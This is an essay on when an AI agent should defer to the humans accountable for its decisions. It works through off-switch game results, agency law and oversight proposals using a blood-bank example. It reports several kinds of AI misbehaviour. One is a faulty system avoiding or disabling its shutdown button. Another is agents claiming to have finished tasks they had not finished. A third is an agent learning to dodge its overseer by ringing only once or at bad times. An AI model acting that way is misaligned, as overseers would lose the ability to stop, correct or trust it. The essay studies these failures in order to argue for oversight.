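An AI system might defer to an accountable human because she may know better, which would make a good outcome more likely. Or it might defer because she will have to answer for the result and should therefore have the final say, whether or not she knows better. These reasons are easy to confuse because both usually favor doing what she says. But when the system is the better judge, only the second still favors deferring, and separating decision making from accountability is meant for systems that judge well.

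### Deferring because the human may know better

The best-known mathematical treatment of the first ground is *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which examines when a robot would have a reason to let a person switch it off. In the game, the robot moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, but it is unsure what that is.

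Let *U* be the value of the planned action to the person, and let switching off be worth 0. The robot's options are then worth:

- Acting at once: E[*U*], the average of the possible values of *U*, weighted by their probabilities.
- Switching off: 0.
- Deferring to a perfect judge: E[max(*U*, 0)], because she allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative.

Since max(*U*, 0) is never lower than *U* or 0, deferring to a perfect judge is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

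Suppose the agent at the blood bank estimates a 0.6 probability that the operation can wait. Releasing the units is worth +10 if the operation can wait and −20 if it can't. Releasing them at once is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the agent would do better to keep them, which is worth 0. But a doctor who knows whether the operation can wait would allow the release if it can and stop it if it can't, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

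Real doctors make mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer at rate *e* in either case, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*.

The value of deferring reaches zero when *e* is about 0.43. If the doctor is wrong more often than that, the agent should leave the units where they are without asking her. If she answered by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth −1. Her answer is valuable only because it depends on the facts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a person who switches a robot off with a bolt of lightning that does the same. The robot can learn something about its plan from the person but not from the lightning.

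In their example, a self-driving car should not defer to a toddler riding alone to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error.

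Engineers could make a system defer more by making it less certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this works, but that a system less certain than its evidence warrants produces less value, especially when it has many options. They also point out that the human is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot that could learn from other sources might have a reason to disable its off switch, find out more, then decide for itself.

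### What obedience costs

The person in the off-switch game can only veto. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines a person who gives orders, which the robot may or may not follow. It compares a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants and does whatever best fits that evidence.

The obedient robot can never do better than the person giving the orders. If the other robot's model of her is right, it does at least as well on average, and better if she sometimes gives bad orders. The less reliable she is, the more it eventually gains, although it learns more slowly from her. In the long run, it follows her orders only when they are the best available.

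Suppose the duty doctor has confused tonight's surgical patient with another. An obedient agent would keep the units because of her mistake. An agent that had learned from three years of her decisions could infer that she would want to release them. In practice, it should first ask her whether she has the right patient, which the robots in this model cannot do.

Milli and colleagues then gave the robot a faulty model of the person. When the model included irrelevant considerations, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than a blindly obedient robot. When the model left out something the person cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than the obedient one, because it couldn't make sense of orders based on the missing consideration and treated them as mistakes. For example, the surgical patient might have rare antibodies that make replacement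 blood very hard to find. If the agent's model of the doctor covers only urgency, stock and travel time, the agent will treat her order to keep the units as a mistake, even though it is the right decision.

Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey an initial batch of orders, ten in their simulation, and check how many its model can explain. If too many look like mistakes, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but err on the side of obedience until then.

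Even a single sensible order can leave the reason for it unclear. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when the same action is best under two different goals, an observer may be unable to tell for certain which goal a person has, even if that person is perfectly rational. The reason for "Keep the units" might be that reservations are binding or that this surgical patient is sicker than her notes suggest. The agent can obey without knowing the reason, but it will need to ask for it before applying the order to another case.

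### When the system's values are wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a worse kind of error, in which the programmers have made a mistake in the system's values. In the paper's example, there is a 10% chance that they got a sign wrong, so that the system counts a certain kind of harm as a benefit. In half of those cases, the system takes an action that is worth -50 to the person but that it scores as +54.

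A shutdown order does not help, because under the faulty values the action looks good whatever the person wants, so nothing the system could learn from her would change its choice. This happens only 5% of the time, but it lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5. Since she can gain at most 2, she can expect to lose overall no matter what orders she gives.

Carey shows that forcing the system to obey a built-in shutdown command makes the game worth playing again. But if the system can avoid situations where someone could press the shutdown button, it will. Giving it a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when its values are correct. Engineers could instead compensate it for exactly what it loses by shutting down, but this fails if it can gain even slightly by avoiding the button. Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and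 that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The system must also have no incentive to remove the module.

An agent that has learned to hold complaints against patients resembles Carey's faulty system. If it withholds blood from such a patient and the doctor objects, it may treat her objection as one more human error. The blood bank should therefore be able to stop the agent without first persuading it that it is wrong.

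### What happens as the system improves

The formula 6 − 14*e* depends only on how likely each party is to be right, not on whether anyone is accountable. Deferring to the doctor would be worth just as much if she were immune from any inquiry, or if the person on the phone were a well-informed stranger. This reason to defer therefore weakens as the agent's judgment improves.

The table keeps the stakes fixed and varies only the agent's confidence that releasing the units is right, assuming that confidence is justified.

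| Chance that the release is right | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which deferring to the doctor no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

An agent that is 99% certain should defer only to a doctor who is wrong less than one time in fifty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in the limiting case, a robot that is certain what a person wants has a reason to defer to her only if she never errs.

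The doctor may still know facts that the agent doesn't, such as what the surgeon told her in the corridor. That is a reason to ask her for those facts, but not to let her decide once she has shared them. A better reason to keep deferring is that Carey's faulty system would be just as confident as a sound one. Until someone has independently checked the agent's judgment, nobody knows which row of the table it belongs in. But good training and thorough testing would gradually remove this reason too.

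### Deferring because the human will answer

If the agent overrides the doctor and the surgical patient dies, the doctor may have to explain to the family a release she had forbidden. That would be unfair to her even if the agent is usually the better judge.

Fairness to the doctor is a weak reason to let a patient die, though. Suppose the agent has been right in nine out of ten of its past disagreements with her. If she always insists on her own view, the wrong patient will get the blood in nine out of ten disagreements. The hospital could be fair to her with much less harm to patients by not holding her accountable for releases she opposed.

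Suppose a blood bank's AI agent obeys staff only when it agrees with them. Under separation, the agent can't be accountable for its decisions, so someone else has to be. If one of them caused harm, the blood bank's director could explain it and repair the harm, as she can for the agent's other decisions. But if a doctor had tried to stop that decision, the patient's family could object that the blood bank had arranged for the doctor to fail. People can fairly hold the director accountable for the agent partly because she and her staff can overrule it, and under this arrangement they can't. Anyone who wants humans to answer for all of the agent's decisions therefore has to leave humans able to change them, however good the agent becomes.

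So the second ground still holds as the agent improves, but patients are worse off whenever the doctor overrules a correct decision. This harm can be kept small, because the doctor can have the final say without deciding every case. The agent may handle hundreds of releases without her. When they disagree, it can give her its reasons and its record in similar disagreements, and a conscientious doctor will often change her mind.

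Being willing to answer for a decision doesn't by itself give someone the authority to make it. A courier who offers to take the blame doesn't gain the right to choose between two patients. The doctor has that right because the hospital appointed her to a role in which people can challenge her decisions and have her removed. Once she holds that role, her accountability is a reason to leave the final say with her.

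The two grounds for deferring affect the agent's confidence differently. If the doctor knows better, her disagreement is evidence that the agent has made a mistake, so the agent should become less confident. If she simply has the final say, the agent can follow her decision without becoming less confident. It should record that it disagreed and why, since pretending to agree would mislead the inquiry.

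Philosophers of war have debated how far authority of this kind extends. *The Weight of Authority in War*, a reply to an article by Renzo, discusses the view that political authority excludes certain considerations from those a soldier should weigh. It argues that this authority can lapse if the excluded considerations are compelling enough, but that the killing of innocent people is not obviously compelling enough. Many people would set a much lower threshold for authority to lapse, and a blood bank should too. A doctor has the authority to decide which of two patients with strong claims gets blood first, but not to withhold blood out of spite.

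### What the final say asks of the human

If the doctor has the final say but approves whatever the agent proposes, her authority benefits no one. Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that some decisions require a human to do more than be available for blame. She considers people who already owe a duty of care to those they decide about, such as judges and doctors. She thinks a person whose insurer denies her a life-saving treatment deserves to have that decision made and communicated by someone who appreciates what it means for her life. Susienka calls this "bearing the moral weight". It is missing when an AI system decides, even if human experts would have reached the same decision.

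On this view, the doctor does not deserve the final say if she only hears a ten-second summary and says yes. She should know what is at stake for both patients, reach her own view, and be prepared to tell the family that the decision was hers.

Susienka's argument is also an objection to separation itself. She concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and an unused power to overrule the agent would not satisfy that right. A defender of separation can reply that emergencies are an exception, because Susienka deliberately sets aside decisions as urgent as those of weapons and self-driving cars, and a patient who is bleeding to death can't wait for a doctor to reflect. That reply doesn't apply when two hospitals want the same rare units for operations next week. The agent could prepare the case overnight and leave the decision to the doctor in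 the morning.

### What is lost by deferring

Philosophers disagree about whether adults should ever settle moral questions by taking someone else's word. Covaci (2019) defines deference as adopting a judgment, or acting on it, solely because of the expertise of the person who gave it. The standard example comes from Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral issues. Rather than think about them, she asks a trustworthy friend. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Nobody would object if she had trusted her friend about whether animals can suffer, but many people find it odd to settle the moral question this way.

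In *Moral Testimony* (2013), Hills explains that Eleanor, who believes eating meat is wrong because someone told her so, lacks moral understanding. Someone who understands why it is wrong can explain it in her own words and reach the right conclusion in similar cases. Like swimming, this takes practice and is hard to learn by being told. Hills also argues that a person who does the right thing only because someone told her to is not acting for the reasons that make it right, so her action has no moral worth. According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Sarah McGrath likewise held in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009) that deference is incompatible with morally worthy action.

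Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, accepts that people who need to defer to others' moral judgment usually should. He finds the fault in the person who defers, because a judgment she takes from someone else may not fit with her feelings, motives and other beliefs in the way a virtuous person's judgments fit with theirs.

Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong. A person who insists on deciding for herself when somebody else is more likely to be right puts other people's interests at needless risk. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, adds that people ask for moral advice all the time, often because they are biased or inexperienced. She thinks some of the examples used against moral deference trouble us for reasons other than the deference itself. For example,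 a man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child is alarming because he needed to ask.

The objection about moral worth does not apply to the blood bank agent. Patients are no worse off if the agent earns no credit for saving them, and separating its decision making from its accountability never depended on its earning any. Howell's objection mostly does not apply either, since nobody needs the agent to have an admirable character.

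The objection about understanding still matters in practice, because an agent that had learned only the doctor's verdicts would not know what to do when the next case differed slightly. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, argues that it is generally worse to keep a moral belief on someone's word than to acquire it that way. A student may reasonably accept a professor's conclusion in class and think it through later, but it is disappointing if, years afterwards, he can still say only that the professor told him so. Similarly, the agent should follow the doctor's order tonight, and someone should give it her reasons before the next such case. Covaci argues that repeated deference interferes with a person's capacity to deliberate. Following orders does not by itself reduce a model's abilities, but training it to defer on every moral question might weaken the competence its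 developers were trying to build.

Enoch's argument applies fully to the agent because it concerns the people at risk rather than the credit due to whoever defers. It is close to a moral version of the off-switch argument and has the same limit. If the agent becomes the better judge, then by Enoch's argument the doctor has a duty to defer to the agent.

The objections matter for her, although they did not matter for the agent. If she approves a release only because the agent is usually right, she can't tell the family why their mother came second. She can avoid this by asking for the agent's reasons and accepting its recommendation if they convince her. Covaci counts that as rational persuasion, not deference. She may still have to trust the agent on some points. Jones and Schroeter (2014) argue that people who deliberate together sometimes need to defer to one another, and that trusting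 themselves too much can derail the discussion.

### Being stopped and taking part

An agent can let people stop it at any time and still refuse some of their commands.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) calls a system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it and, in particular, does not work against its operators to avoid being shut down. It compares a system that resists correction to an employee who exploits legal technicalities and manipulates his colleagues to prevent the company from firing him. An employee who refuses to falsify a record, but leaves when the company fires him, is not resisting in this way.

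Suppose the doctor orders the agent to send the four units to a private clinic owned by a friend, who wants them as a spare supply, while the bleeding patient goes without. The agent should refuse, tell her it has refused, and record the order. It should not give her a false stock count or lock her out of the system. If she switches it off and carries the units to the clinic herself, she is accountable for doing so.

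The agent should refuse without resisting shutdown, even though this may seem too passive when a life is at stake, because it could be wrong about the clinic. Perhaps a patient there has begun to bleed and the doctor was too hurried to explain. If the agent refuses by mistake, she can still send the blood another way after a delay, but if it resists being stopped by mistake, nobody can correct it. Microsoft's draft code also combines refusal with accepting shutdown.

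A system that refuses a request can also offer a better alternative. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) describes how a care-home robot should "intelligently disobey" requests that would cause harm and suggest another solution where it can. If a resident with a mental condition asks for a knife in the dining room, the robot might offer to cut up the food instead.

*Against Moral Deference* (Yang, 2026) considers a system that states its concerns, explains why an instruction is wrong and proposes alternatives, but must still carry it out. Yang would excuse the system as we excuse a person who acts under coercion. Under separation, the agent needs no excuse, and its objections would not help the patient who went without blood. The agent should refuse to take part in carrying out an order like the one about the clinic.

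The agent should not refuse whenever it disagrees, because refusal can be a form of control. If only the agent can open the blood bank's refrigerator, its refusal overrules the doctor, so the blood bank should keep a key of its own. When the doctor and the agent merely disagree about which of two patients has the stronger claim to the blood, the agent should state its objection and then do as she says.

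Stopping the agent can be dangerous too. The off-switch game gives stopping a value of 0, but stopping the blood bank's agent could leave a van full of blood waiting at a junction for instructions. The hospital needs a safe way to shut the agent down, such as having it hand open requests to the staff on duty and let deliveries already on the road continue. The agent can tell the doctor that stopping it now would endanger a patient. If she repeats the order, it should hand over its work and stop.

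## When the accountable humans are absent

At two in the morning, the blood bank agent rings the duty doctor about the last four units, and she doesn't answer. Her right to make the final decision doesn't help if she gives no response. What the agent should do next depends partly on why she didn't answer.

### Four kinds of absence

The doctor may be temporarily unreachable because she is asleep, in an operating theatre or cut off by a network failure. She still has her authority, and her past words or actions usually indicate what she would want. The agent can defer to her by following those indications, avoiding steps she could not undo, and handing the decision back when she answers.

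The accountable human may also be present in name only, approving every release within two seconds. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used 163,487 Reddit posts to identify 23 ways in which agents fail the people who delegate to them, then asked 73 experienced users about each. The failures that users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. The survey collected opinions and did not measure what people missed, but users who had experienced a failure thought it easier to notice than users who had not. A doctor who has never known the agent to overlook a surgeon's message may therefore be especially likely to miss it.

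In the off-switch game, deferring to someone who always says yes has the same value as acting without her. The agent can ask the doctor to choose between the two patients instead of asking her to confirm its own choice, and it can tell the director how quickly she approves. But it must still obey the doctor when she says no, because an agent that could ignore its overseer whenever it judged her inattentive could decide how much oversight it had.

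Sometimes the rota is blank because a doctor resigned and nobody replaced her. The agent then has no individual to defer to, but it can follow the blood bank's written policy and report the vacancy to the director. The vacancy doesn't give it the doctor's powers. Ibrahim and Li (2026) propose software that lets an agent act only under a delegation from a user in *Overlaying Governance*. The delegation can expire, and the agent can pass on only narrower powers than its own. If the blood bank applied this strictly, the agent would stop when the last doctor's delegation ran out. It is sensible to stop the agent from making new decisions, but dangerous to stop it while a van is already carrying blood.

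Finally, someone without authority may take the doctor's place. A man rings, says he is covering for her, and orders the units sent to his clinic. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, an agent must obey the lawful instructions of the principal and of people the principal has designated. Apparent authority must come from something the principal did, so the caller cannot create it by sounding confident. The agent should ring the director on a number the caller did not supply, and meanwhile follow the last instructions from someone who had authority. The caller may be a new doctor whom the director forgot to add to the rota. If he says a refrigerator has failed, the agent should check the temperature whoever he is.

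### Deciding without an answer

With nobody to ask, the agent could wait, follow standing instructions, do what the director would probably approve, or act on its own judgment.

Waiting is right when delay does little harm, as when two hospitals want the same units for operations next week. Tonight, waiting would favor the surgical patient by default.

Standing instructions can't cover every situation, but they are the best substitute for the doctor because someone accountable had time to think when writing them. A rule allowing the agent to release reserved units to save a life when the operation can wait would settle most of this case.

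Where they run out, the agent can ask what the director would say if she knew what it knows. Her answer can differ from its own judgment. If she has always put reservations first in borderline cases, the agent should too, even if it would weigh them differently, because she will have to explain the decision, and that is easier if it follows her priorities. Engineers could test the agent's predictions by hiding some of her past decisions and asking it to guess them. They should include unusual cases, where an agent might confuse what she would approve with what it thinks she ought to approve.

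The agent should use its own judgment only when instructions and predictions both fail, delay would cause serious harm, and the action is within the powers it already has.

### When waiting is worth it

The off-switch game assumes that the person answers. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the operation can wait. As before, releasing the units is worth +10 if it can and −20 if it can't, and keeping them is worth 0. Releasing them at once is worth

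0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.

A doctor who knew the facts would raise this to 9, because she would stop the release in the bad case. But the agent reaches her in time only with probability *p*, and the delay costs *c* whether or not she answers. If the agent keeps the units when it can't reach her, deferring is worth 9*p* − *c*. Deferring therefore beats acting at once only if

*p* > (7 + *c*)/9.

If delay does no harm, deferring is better than acting at once only when the agent has a more than 78% chance of reaching her. If *c* is 1, the chance must be above 89%. Once *c* reaches 2, deferring is no better even if she is certain to answer.

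The agent can also ring her first and release the units if she doesn't answer, provided the blood would still arrive in time. That is worth 9*p* + 7(1 − *p*) − *c*, or 7 + 2*p* − *c*.

| Chance of reaching the doctor | Cost of delay | Release at once | Ring, and keep the units if no answer | Ring, and release if no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 7 | 4.5 | 8 |
| 50% | 2 | 7 | 2.5 | 6 |
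| 90% | 0 | 7 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| 90% | 2 | 7 | 6.1 | 6.8 |

Ringing the doctor first is best when waiting does little harm, and the agent can often reduce that harm. If a courier needs ten minutes to arrive, the agent can summon him and ring the doctor at the same time, so the first ten minutes of waiting do almost no harm.

Now suppose the surgical patient has rare antibodies and nobody could replace the units, so a wrong release is worth −200. Releasing them is then worth 9 − 20 = −11, so the agent should not release them on its own. Deferring is still worth 9*p* − *c*, because the doctor would stop a bad release. The agent should ring her if 9*p* is greater than *c*, and keep the units if she doesn't answer.

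These results depend on the agent's confidence. Acting alone is better than keeping the units if the agent is more than 67% sure it is right when a mistake is scored at −20, but it must be more than 95% sure when a mistake is scored at −200. In the −200 case, an agent that was 97% sure but right only 90% of the time would expect to gain 3.7 by acting alone, but would actually lose 11 on average. Choosing between −20 and −200 is also partly a moral judgment, which the director should make in advance.

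The calculation leaves out the doctor's claim to the final say. She has that claim because she is the accountable person, and she keeps it when her phone is out of range. This gives the agent another reason to prefer options she can still reverse. Tomašev and colleagues also want stricter limits on irreversible tasks than on reversible ones.

### Emergency powers in law

Courts have long had to decide what someone may do for a person he cannot reach. In an 1888 Missouri Supreme Court case, a man had sent a messenger to fetch a Dr. McCowen for his sick wife. The messenger could not get McCowen, and he hired another doctor rather than ride fourteen miles back for instructions. The court treated this as an emergency that widened the messenger's authority.

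Under section 47 of the American Law Institute's first Restatement of Agency, an agent may act on his own judgment when an unforeseen situation arises that his instructions don't cover and he can't practicably communicate with the principal. He may do what he reasonably believes necessary to prevent substantial loss to the interests in his charge. The second Restatement, published in 1958, kept the rule in the same section. Chief Justice Stearns (1934), in *De Pasquale v. Societa De M. S. Maria*, applied it to a Rhode Island benefit society whose president had sued its other officers in the society's name. A court order stopped them from holding a meeting, so for a time the society could not formally decide anything. Stearns held that the officers had authority to hire a lawyer to defend the society, as they had done.

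Other versions set different tests. Under the Indian Contract Act's section *Agent's authority in an emergency*, an agent may do what a person of ordinary prudence would do to protect himself from loss. For example, an agent in Calcutta with orders to send provisions to Cuttack may sell them if they would spoil on the way. The Montana Code Annotated's *When agent may disobey instructions* (2013) goes further by letting an agent disobey the principal when this is clearly in the principal's interest and there is no time to ask.

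Putney writes in *Rights Of Agent In Cases Of Emergency*, part of an old legal handbook, that an agent with general authority has both a right and a duty to act in an emergency, and that the unusual authority ends when the emergency does. In *A. V. Wills & Sons v. Irby* (Arkansas Courts, 1923), a foreman hired an undertaker after one of his workers died in an accident. The foreman could have committed the employer to pay for urgent treatment, but not for a funeral.

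Courts sometimes find an agency that nobody agreed to. Thomson Reuters' *Law of Agency* describes this "agency of necessity" as rare, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that it does not depend on the principal's consent. In an 1874 English case, a railway paid to stable a horse that nobody had collected from the station, and the court made the owner reimburse it. In 1921 another English railway lost its case after selling a delayed load of spoiling tomatoes, because it could have asked the owner first. An agent that rang the doctor once and gave up would be in much the same position as the second railway.

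Civil-law systems, such as those of Germany and France, have rules on managing another person's affairs without being asked. Under the German Civil Code, someone who steps in must follow the other person's interests and actual or presumed wishes, notify them as soon as practicable, and wait for their decision unless delay would be dangerous. French law requires someone who steps in to carry on until the other person can take over.

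Doctors may treat an unconscious patient without consent when the treatment can't wait, but they may not override a refusal they know about. An Ontario doctor gave blood to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness after seeing the card she carried to refuse transfusions. The transfusion may well have saved her life, but in 1990 Ontario's Court of Appeal upheld damages of C$20,000 against him.

When someone acts without authority, the principal can approve the act later. This is called ratification, and it makes the principal answerable as if she had authorised the act from the start, provided she knew the important facts when she approved it. The Arkansas employer would have had to pay for the funeral if it had ratified the foreman's arrangement, but the court found too little evidence that it had.

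### Which conditions an AI system can meet

Despite their differences, these rules have several conditions in common:

- Serious harm will probably occur before anyone can get a decision from the person in charge.
- The one who steps in acts for that person's benefit, as a reasonable person would, and not against wishes he knows about.
- He does no more than the emergency requires.
- He hands back control and explains what he did.

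Most of the rules also require that somebody had already entrusted him with the matter.

An AI system probably can't use these rules directly. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents under common law. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, instead use agency law to specify harms to avoid and goals to meet, and leave the methods to engineers.

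The blood bank agent can do some of this better than a person. The director has put the stock in its care, and it can ring five numbers at once and log the time of each call. It is less reliable at recognising an emergency, since language models sometimes miss important facts among irrelevant ones. Good faith is harder still to establish, because it concerns motives, and behavioural tests can't settle whether the agent has any.

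*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that a human agent becomes liable for what he does beyond his authority, which also gives him a reason not to declare emergencies too readily. The blood bank agent can't be held liable, so its limits have to be enforced before it acts. For instance, the stock system could block the release of more than a set number of reserved units a night without a doctor's code. Desai and Riedl think such controls in the interfaces between programs can arguably constrain an AI agent more strongly than the law constrains a human one.

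The legal rules also mostly assume that one person's interests are at stake. The messenger did not take Mrs. Sparkman's doctor from another patient.

That case, *Bartlett v. Sparkman*, was about whether the messenger's choice bound her husband. At the blood bank, helping one patient means taking blood promised to another. Emergency law therefore supports the agent acting without the doctor more than it supports the agent choosing one patient over the other.

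Ratification also works differently for software. A human agent may have to answer alone for an act the principal refuses to ratify, but the director can't leave the blood bank agent to answer for a release she refuses to ratify. If she does ratify it, she can tell the family that she would have done the same. She should base her decision on the information the agent had at the time, since approving only the releases that turned out well would reward luck.

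### Overseeing an agent before it acts

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that people should do much of their oversight before an agent starts work, because checking every action would defeat the purpose of using an agent and checking overall patterns afterwards can come too late. In their example, an agent handles the correspondence of a research group's leader. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, and no single refusal would alert her, but over a week it turns away a disproportionate number of students who need supervision.

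They propose that she write a "normative agenda" that states the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, what it should weigh when rules do not settle a case, and when it must hand a decision to a human. She then compares what the agent did with the agenda and revises the agenda. The blood bank's director might discover this way that releases made in the doctor's absence nearly always favor the large city hospital.

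Baum and colleagues also apply Kiener's strict moral answerability to the person who sets the agenda, for harms that her role requires her to guard against. Shoemaker had objected that people are not answerable for a harm if they had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues follow Kiener in replying that she had that opportunity earlier, when she could take precautions. So being asleep doesn't excuse the director from answering the family's questions. If she wrote the agenda carelessly, she may deserve blame too. If the software failed to follow a sound agenda, its provider must answer for that.

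This reply is convincing for harms that a precaution could have addressed, but weaker for kinds of harm nobody had imagined. The agenda must also specify what the agent does when it runs unattended at night and nobody answers, because a condition for handing a decision to a human is useful only if a human is there to take it.

Baum and colleagues recognise that written agendas and inspection records can become "oversight theatre". They cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, and conclude that organisations should postpone using high-risk agents they can't yet oversee effectively. For the blood bank, that might mean letting the agent handle ordinary requests at night but keeping a doctor on site for reserved units.

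### Rules for unattended work

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec requires a model and its user to share a clear understanding of what the model may do on its own. This "scope of autonomy" covers which goals the model may pursue, what costs and side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause for approval. Every scope has a shutdown timer, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new scope. Any other agents the model uses must work within the same limits. If it can't finish a task within them, it should notify the user and ask for approval. It may never exceed them, even when doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. OpenAI did not mention these rules in the changes it listed in August 2026.

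A human agent in Montana has more freedom than this. One reason is that emergencies are easy to fake. OpenAI tells its models not to reinterpret their rules even if a message warns that thousands of people will die otherwise. If the blood bank agent could break its rules in any emergency, a thief could get blood by inventing a bleeding patient.

Long unattended runs also give a model more chances to go wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model built for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, then added new tests and monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

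Strict limits can lead to a death if a real emergency falls outside them. The director can reduce that danger by including emergencies in the agent's scope beforehand. She could let the agent release up to four reserved units a night when no doctor answers, under conditions she has chosen. She should also set the timer to run out at the morning handover, when someone can renew it.

### Who answers for the absence

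Suppose a doctor on call misses the agent's calls on one night in twenty. With only one doctor, the blood bank will have no one to ask on about eighteen nights a year. A second doctor who missed calls equally often, but independently, would reduce this to about one night a year. A director who declines to hire the second doctor accepts about seventeen more such nights a year, and she must answer for them even though she did not choose which nights they would be. If managers above her refused the money, they must answer too. Two doctors on the same phone network would offer less protection, since one failure could cut off both.

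Repeated absences also stop being emergencies under section 47, which covers situations nobody foresaw. After the third or fourth missed call, the director should have written instructions for the next one.

The doctor would deserve blame for silencing her phone to avoid a difficult decision, but not for missing a call because the network failed. A blood bank that questions doctors about the releases they approve but never about the calls they miss gives them a reason not to answer. A developer who sold the agent as needing no supervision should explain the evidence for that claim.

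The agent could also help cause the absence. If its training rewarded fast releases, it might learn to give up on calling the doctor after one ring, or to call when she is usually in the operating theatre. Engineers should therefore compare how often it acts alone with how often someone could have reached her.

### A decision at the blood bank

Suppose the director's instructions allow the agent to release reserved units in an emergency but do not cover cases where the doctor can't be reached. The request arrives at 2:00, and the blood must leave by 2:20 to be of use. The agent rings the doctor, her deputy and the director, and orders a courier. It calls the requesting hospital back on its listed number to confirm that the request is real, and learns that the patient needs two units in the next hour. The surgical ward says that its patient is stable and that the operation can wait until Thursday.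 A van with fresh supplies is due at six, and no other blood bank can deliver sooner.

By 2:12 the courier is ready and nobody with authority has answered. The agent should send two units and keep the other two. The director has released reserved blood in similar cases whenever the operation could wait, so the agent has good evidence that she would approve. Two units are enough for the next hour, and the surgical patient keeps some protection. The doctor can recall the courier if she rings before he arrives. The agent should keep trying to reach her, because the bleeding patient may soon need the remaining units, and sending those would be a new decision.

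If the surgical patient had the rare antibodies, the agent should keep all four units and tell the hospital immediately, so that it can look elsewhere.

In the hardest variant, the director has forbidden the agent to release reserved units without a doctor's approval under any circumstances. A conscientious night manager might break that rule to save the patient, and most people would admire him for it. The agent should still obey it. The director may have written the rule because she did not trust the agent to recognise a genuine emergency, and the agent's confidence doesn't resolve that doubt. But a patient may die because of the rule, and the director would have to answer for writing it without an exception. Someone on site should therefore have the authority to use the blood bank's own key to the refrigerator.

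Immediately after sending the two units, the agent should tell the surgical ward that half its reserved blood is gone, so that staff can watch their patient more closely and look for replacement blood. When the doctor answers, she takes over any decision still open. The agent should tell her what it has sent, what she can still reverse, and when the next decision is due.

In addition to its usual record of a decision, the agent should list every call and its time, and explain why it expected the director to approve. Without these details, she could not properly ratify the release.

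American blood bank regulations similarly require a physician to sign a complete written justification when staff speed up an emergency transfusion to save a life. The agent could draft the justification, but a doctor should sign it only if she agrees with it. If she or the director would have kept the units, she should put that in the record and tell the families if they ask, and the director should change the agent's instructions before the next night.
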